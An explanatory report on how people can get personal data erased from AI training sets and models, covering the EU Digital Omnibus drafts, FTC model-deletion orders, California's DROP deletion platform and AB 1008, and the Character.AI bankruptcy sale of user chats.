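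The Council's text would largely settle the first condition, because the GDPR would then treat developing AI as a legitimate interest and a regulator could hardly decide otherwise. If Cornelißen is right, the woman could still argue that the developer did not need pages about a private person's old conviction, or that her interests outweigh the developer's. If noyb is right, she would lose most of those arguments too.

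Because she has a conviction, she could also cite Article 10 of the GDPR, which generally bars private companies from processing criminal records without specific authorisation in EU or national law. The developer might reply that the new AI article provides this authorisation, and a court would have to decide.

If the training was lawful, her best remaining option is to object. The developer must then prove that it has compelling grounds to continue. But she can only object if she knows that the developer has the pages, and the EDPB's draft guidelines acknowledge that companies often scrape the web without people noticing. A developer may not have to inform people individually if that would take disproportionate effort.

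An objection also takes effect only from the day she makes it. The developer would have to remove the pages from its training set and leave them out of the next model, but the training it had already done would remain lawful. She would therefore have a weaker case for changing the current model than if the developer had broken the law from the start. Either way, she would face the disputed question of whether a model contains personal data.

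The Commission's version would have given people an unconditional right to object. The Council's version refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, so the woman would have to give reasons relating to her particular situation. For someone seeking erasure, this may be the most important difference between the two texts.

With fewer findings of unlawful training, more people would have to make their own requests, as they did in Michigan. Most organisations in the audit had received no requests in two years, and some had cited a legitimate interest without weighing it against the person's interests. Lawmakers who want to rely more on objections should at least require companies to record how they decided each one. People who worry about the historical record may still prefer objections, because an objection concerns one person's data and leaves room to consider the public interest. A ruling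 that a developer had no right to train on news pages could remove millions of them regardless of their value.

The text would also make it rare for people to get their data erased by withdrawing consent, because companies would not need consent for training. But the Council would add a rule that sensitive data, such as health information, could be in training data only incidentally, and that a company would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Under the GDPR, an output filter could then replace deletion in some cases, although CNIL treats filters as a last resort.

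A new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name, could rule out some erasure requests. Such data would not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the people behind the codes. If a developer bought pseudonymised court files, the woman might have no right to make it erase hers, though she could still go to the organisation that held the key linking codes to names. Much would depend on how well the names were coded, and the audit found such coding unreliable. The Council wants the EDPB to explain what good pseudonymisation and anonymisation require.

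### What Parliament has still to do

None of this is law yet. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

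Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament will then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. The negotiators could end the argument between noyb and Cornelißen by writing the balancing test into the article itself. They could also restore the unconditional right to object.

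## Orders to delete models and California's single deletion request

Even an unconditional right to object would help only people who know which company has their data. Two American approaches rely less on that knowledge. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, has made companies delete whole models without a request from anyone whose data was used to train them. California lets residents file a single deletion request that goes to every registered data broker.

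### What the FTC has made companies delete

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. According to the FTC (2021), the company had switched it on for everyone outside the European Union and three US states, with no way to turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

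Besides those photos, the settlement made Everalbum delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). In earlier settlements, Google had paid $170 million in a children's privacy case and Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users, but neither had to give up any algorithms. Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the new requirement an "important course correction".

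In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The agencies alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models built from that data.

The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid involved something closer to a criminal record. Its shops used face recognition to spot people staff had previously suspected of theft or other trouble, and the system often flagged the wrong person. In effect, Rite Aid kept its own criminal records, which no court had tested or could clear. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also ordered the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell the outside companies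 involved to do the same. A 2024 order likewise required the antivirus company Avast to delete algorithms derived from people's browsing histories.

Hutson and colleagues report that Everalbum had to document its deletions under FTC oversight, and that WW and Kurbo had to report regularly on compliance. Showing that a model was deleted is simpler than certifying unlearning, because the company doesn't have to show what the model has forgotten. But the company still can't prove that no engineer kept a copy.

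These orders protected people who never complained and may not have known they had reason to. But the FTC can act only against a company that has broken the law, and it chooses its own cases. If a developer copied an accurate newspaper report about the woman's theft, the FTC would have little reason to object under American law.

### When deleting a model is too much

The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a group that generally favours business. Read literally, that wording would require deleting a model developed with even one user's photo. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on ten trillion words, including a dozen 500-word pages that mention the woman's theft. Those pages make up less than a billionth of the text. Deleting the model because of them would also discard everything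 it had learned from the rest.

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, whom Hutson and colleagues cite, argues that deleting a model can be a grossly disproportionate penalty. He wants courts to consider how much the company was to blame, how much the tainted data contributed to the model, and whether a less drastic remedy would work.

Hutson and colleagues mostly accept this, although Hutson had earlier praised model deletion as a sanction. They want regulators to match the remedy to the harm. If a company had trained a model on face data without consent, a settlement could require it to retrain or adjust the model to remove the influence of that data. If the company had misused most of the training data, or could not separate the lawful data from the unlawful, it might have to delete the model.

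Their settlement would name the permitted methods, the tests and a deadline. A company that missed the deadline would have to delete all or part of the model. The settlement could include filters, but the company could not count them as deletion. The company would also have to list every model derived from the original and correct or retrain each one.

The threat of deletion gives developers a reason to track their data in advance, since a company that can't find the tainted data may lose the whole model. Someone must still decide whether the removal worked, and the available tests often give conflicting results. Regulators may hesitate to shut down a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, and Hutson and colleagues expect a public backlash if they try. A large company could probably negotiate, but a small one might lose its only product.

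The objection about proportion seems decisive when one person asks for erasure. It is weaker against an order like the one Everalbum received, which responded to the company's treatment of its users in general. If Everalbum had deleted the photos and kept the models, it would still have had most of what it gained by misleading people.

### One request to every data broker

California's Delete Act of 2023 still leaves individuals to decide whether to request deletion, but it removes most of the work. If the woman had moved to California instead of France, she could use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) after showing that she lives there. The state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), describes the procedure in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). She would spend less than ten minutes entering details such as her email address,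 and the platform would turn them into hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from the original text and that is hard to convert back.

Each broker hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches, so a broker that has never held her email address learns little from the request. Phone numbers are less protected because there are few enough that a broker could hash them all. Matching can fail if the broker holds only an old address. She can add details such as her car's identification number to improve her chances, and check the results with a tracking number.

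Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new deletion requests at least every 45 days. A broker then has 45 days to delete the matching data, opt the person out of sales or conclude that it has no match, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A request can therefore take about 90 days, the limit given in JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. Someone who asked on 1 January may have had to wait until the end of October, because brokers did not have to start collecting requests until August.

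Brokers must also keep a list of people who have requested deletion, so that they don't collect or sell the same data again. If a broker can't resolve a request, it must at least stop selling that person's data. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* adds that the duty applies to data held by a broker's contractors, which the FCRA's dispute rules don't always cover.

The exemptions limit how much the Act helps someone with a criminal record. According to JD Supra, brokers need not delete information that the government makes public. The Act also exempts companies to the extent that the FCRA covers them, which excludes most of the background checks that employers and landlords buy. DROP could remove the woman's phone number from a people-search site but leave her conviction there. If a court later sealed the record, she could argue that the government no longer makes it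 public, but she might have to do so with each broker herself.

### Who has used it

More than 18,000 people sent requests in the first 48 hours, and the total passed 242,000 by 27 February, according to White's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that it had passed 300,000 by 2 June. The pace had dropped from about 4,000 people a day to about 600. The total was still less than 1% of Californians, though nobody knows how many of the others would want their data deleted.

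Even so, 300,000 people asking 580 brokers makes 174 million requests that nobody had to write separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that about 150 of some 570 brokers had reported no deletion requests under the older right, which required people to ask one company at a time. Many people had probably never heard of those companies. DROP reaches brokers that people don't know about, but unlike automatic record clearing, it only helps people who know it exists.

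Apostol (2026), in *California Launches DROP Centralized Data Deletion Tool for Residents*, puts the penalty for failing to register or delete at $200 a day. Under the statute, the deletion penalty applies to each request separately, so a broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that enforcement has so far focused on failure to register. In January 2026, for example, CalPrivacy fined S&P Global $62,600, or $200 for each of 313 days.

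A regulator can easily prove that a broker failed to register, but it needs access to the broker's files to find out whether the broker deleted what it should have. CalPrivacy planned to review what brokers did with requests in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Brokers must also undergo independent audits every three years, but these start only in January 2028, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform Update* (2026). Until then, the woman depends largely on the brokers' own reports. An auditor could borrow Chien's approach and check a sample of people who had asked for deletion.

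### Where AI companies fit in

CalPrivacy defines a data broker as a business that gathers and sells information about consumers who didn't give it that information directly. AI developers gather such information from the web, but it is less clear whether they sell it. A company that licenses a scraped dataset full of names and addresses probably does. A company that charges for a chatbot mainly sells a service, although a lawyer could argue that paid answers about named people amount to selling their information. On the more natural reading, running a chatbot doesn't make OpenAI a data broker.

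DROP can still affect AI training, because developers may buy data from brokers. Since 2026, brokers have had to report whether they sold or shared personal data with developers of generative AI in the previous year. If a broker deletes the woman's details in September, it can't sell them for a model trained in December, but a model trained in June will not change.

A separate California law, AB 1008, has applied to the models themselves since January 2025. It amended the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), whose definition of personal information now covers information in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A company in California therefore can't rely on Hamburg's argument that a model's parameters contain no personal data, at least where the system can output such data.

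AB 1008 clarifies the definition but doesn't create a new right or prescribe a method of deletion. The CCPA's right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. The Act also excludes much lawfully public information, including government records and information in widely distributed media. A user whose chats a company used for training may therefore have a claim, but the woman probably doesn't, because the developer got the information about her theft from a newspaper. The CCPA's right to correct inaccurate information isn't limited to what the person supplied. A Californian in Holmen's position could try requesting a correction instead, though the company might reply that it doesn't "maintain" a story its model invented.

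The words "capable of outputting" may also make filters more attractive, because a company could argue that a system with a working filter is no longer capable of producing the information. That argument is plausible for a hosted chatbot if testers can't get past the filter. It fails for a downloadable model, and it is doubtful even for a hosted one if the company's staff can still run the model without the filter.

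### When the chatbot company goes bankrupt

All these duties depend on a company to carry them out. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims. Users had talked about their mental health and relationships with the service's characters, some of which posed as therapists. The California Attorney General's office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that the service had more than 21 million American accounts, of which over 2.1 million were registered to minors.

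The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). This matters because American bankruptcy law mainly restricts such sales when the company's privacy policy forbids them. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. The judge at first only encouraged appointing one, but the case had an ombudsman by 18 November.

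State attorneys general set nine conditions for any buyer, including no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to and advertising opt-outs that apply to the whole account (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Under the contract Character.ai then signed, however, the court would have to approve the transfer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company's assurances about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer would not be liable for "any user interactions" before that date.

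The prospective buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as opening bidder. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret. The judge allowed the bid only if the company named the backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors. Users could hardly judge whether to leave their chats with a company without knowing who owned it.

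Calli Schroeder of the privacy group EPIC, quoted in its *Character.AI Chat Logs for 20M Users Enter Chapter 11 Sale*, described bankruptcy as a way to get out of all privacy obligations "free of charge". That goes a little too far, because the terms improved after the states objected. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the platform on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, and that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer, since the data move with the service so that users can keep their accounts and chat histories, which many probably want to do. The court has not yet approved the sale but has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

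Until the sale closes, deletion requests still go to Character Technologies. Afterwards the buyer will hold the adult accounts, and state privacy laws can apply to it as they did to the seller. If a request is still open on closing day, the user would have to ask the buyer to finish it, and the buyer might treat it as the seller's responsibility. The court could prevent this by making the buyer take over open requests, along with the records of earlier opt-outs and deletions. Even a completed request may not remove everything. The *Character.ai Privacy Policy* lets the company keep a character that a user has shared with others, even after she deletes her account.

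Excluding minors' accounts also depends on knowing which users are minors. The states warned that the company may have classified many children's data as adult data, and the account of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would presumably be transferred with the adults' accounts.

The sale also includes the AI models, regardless of whose chats they were trained on. On 20 November the states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on them, citing the Everalbum and Kurbo orders. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) supports a pause until the court knows how the company built its models. The states say the company told the buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are reliable, the court could follow Hutson and colleagues and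 exclude only the models that depend on improperly used data. The court has a reason to be reluctant, because each model it excludes may leave less money for creditors.

The minors' chats will stay with a company that is selling its business and may soon have no staff. In its announcement, the company didn't say who will delete them or when. A British case shows how a collapsed company can fail to meet its obligations over personal data. The American academic David Carroll asked the group behind Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, for the data it held on him. The group collapsed in 2018, and in January 2019 a court fined one of its companies £15,000 for ignoring the British regulator's order to answer him, but the fine did not get Carroll his data. A bankruptcy court could do better by requiring the company to delete whatever data it doesn't sell and to set aside money for the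 deletion before it pays its creditors.
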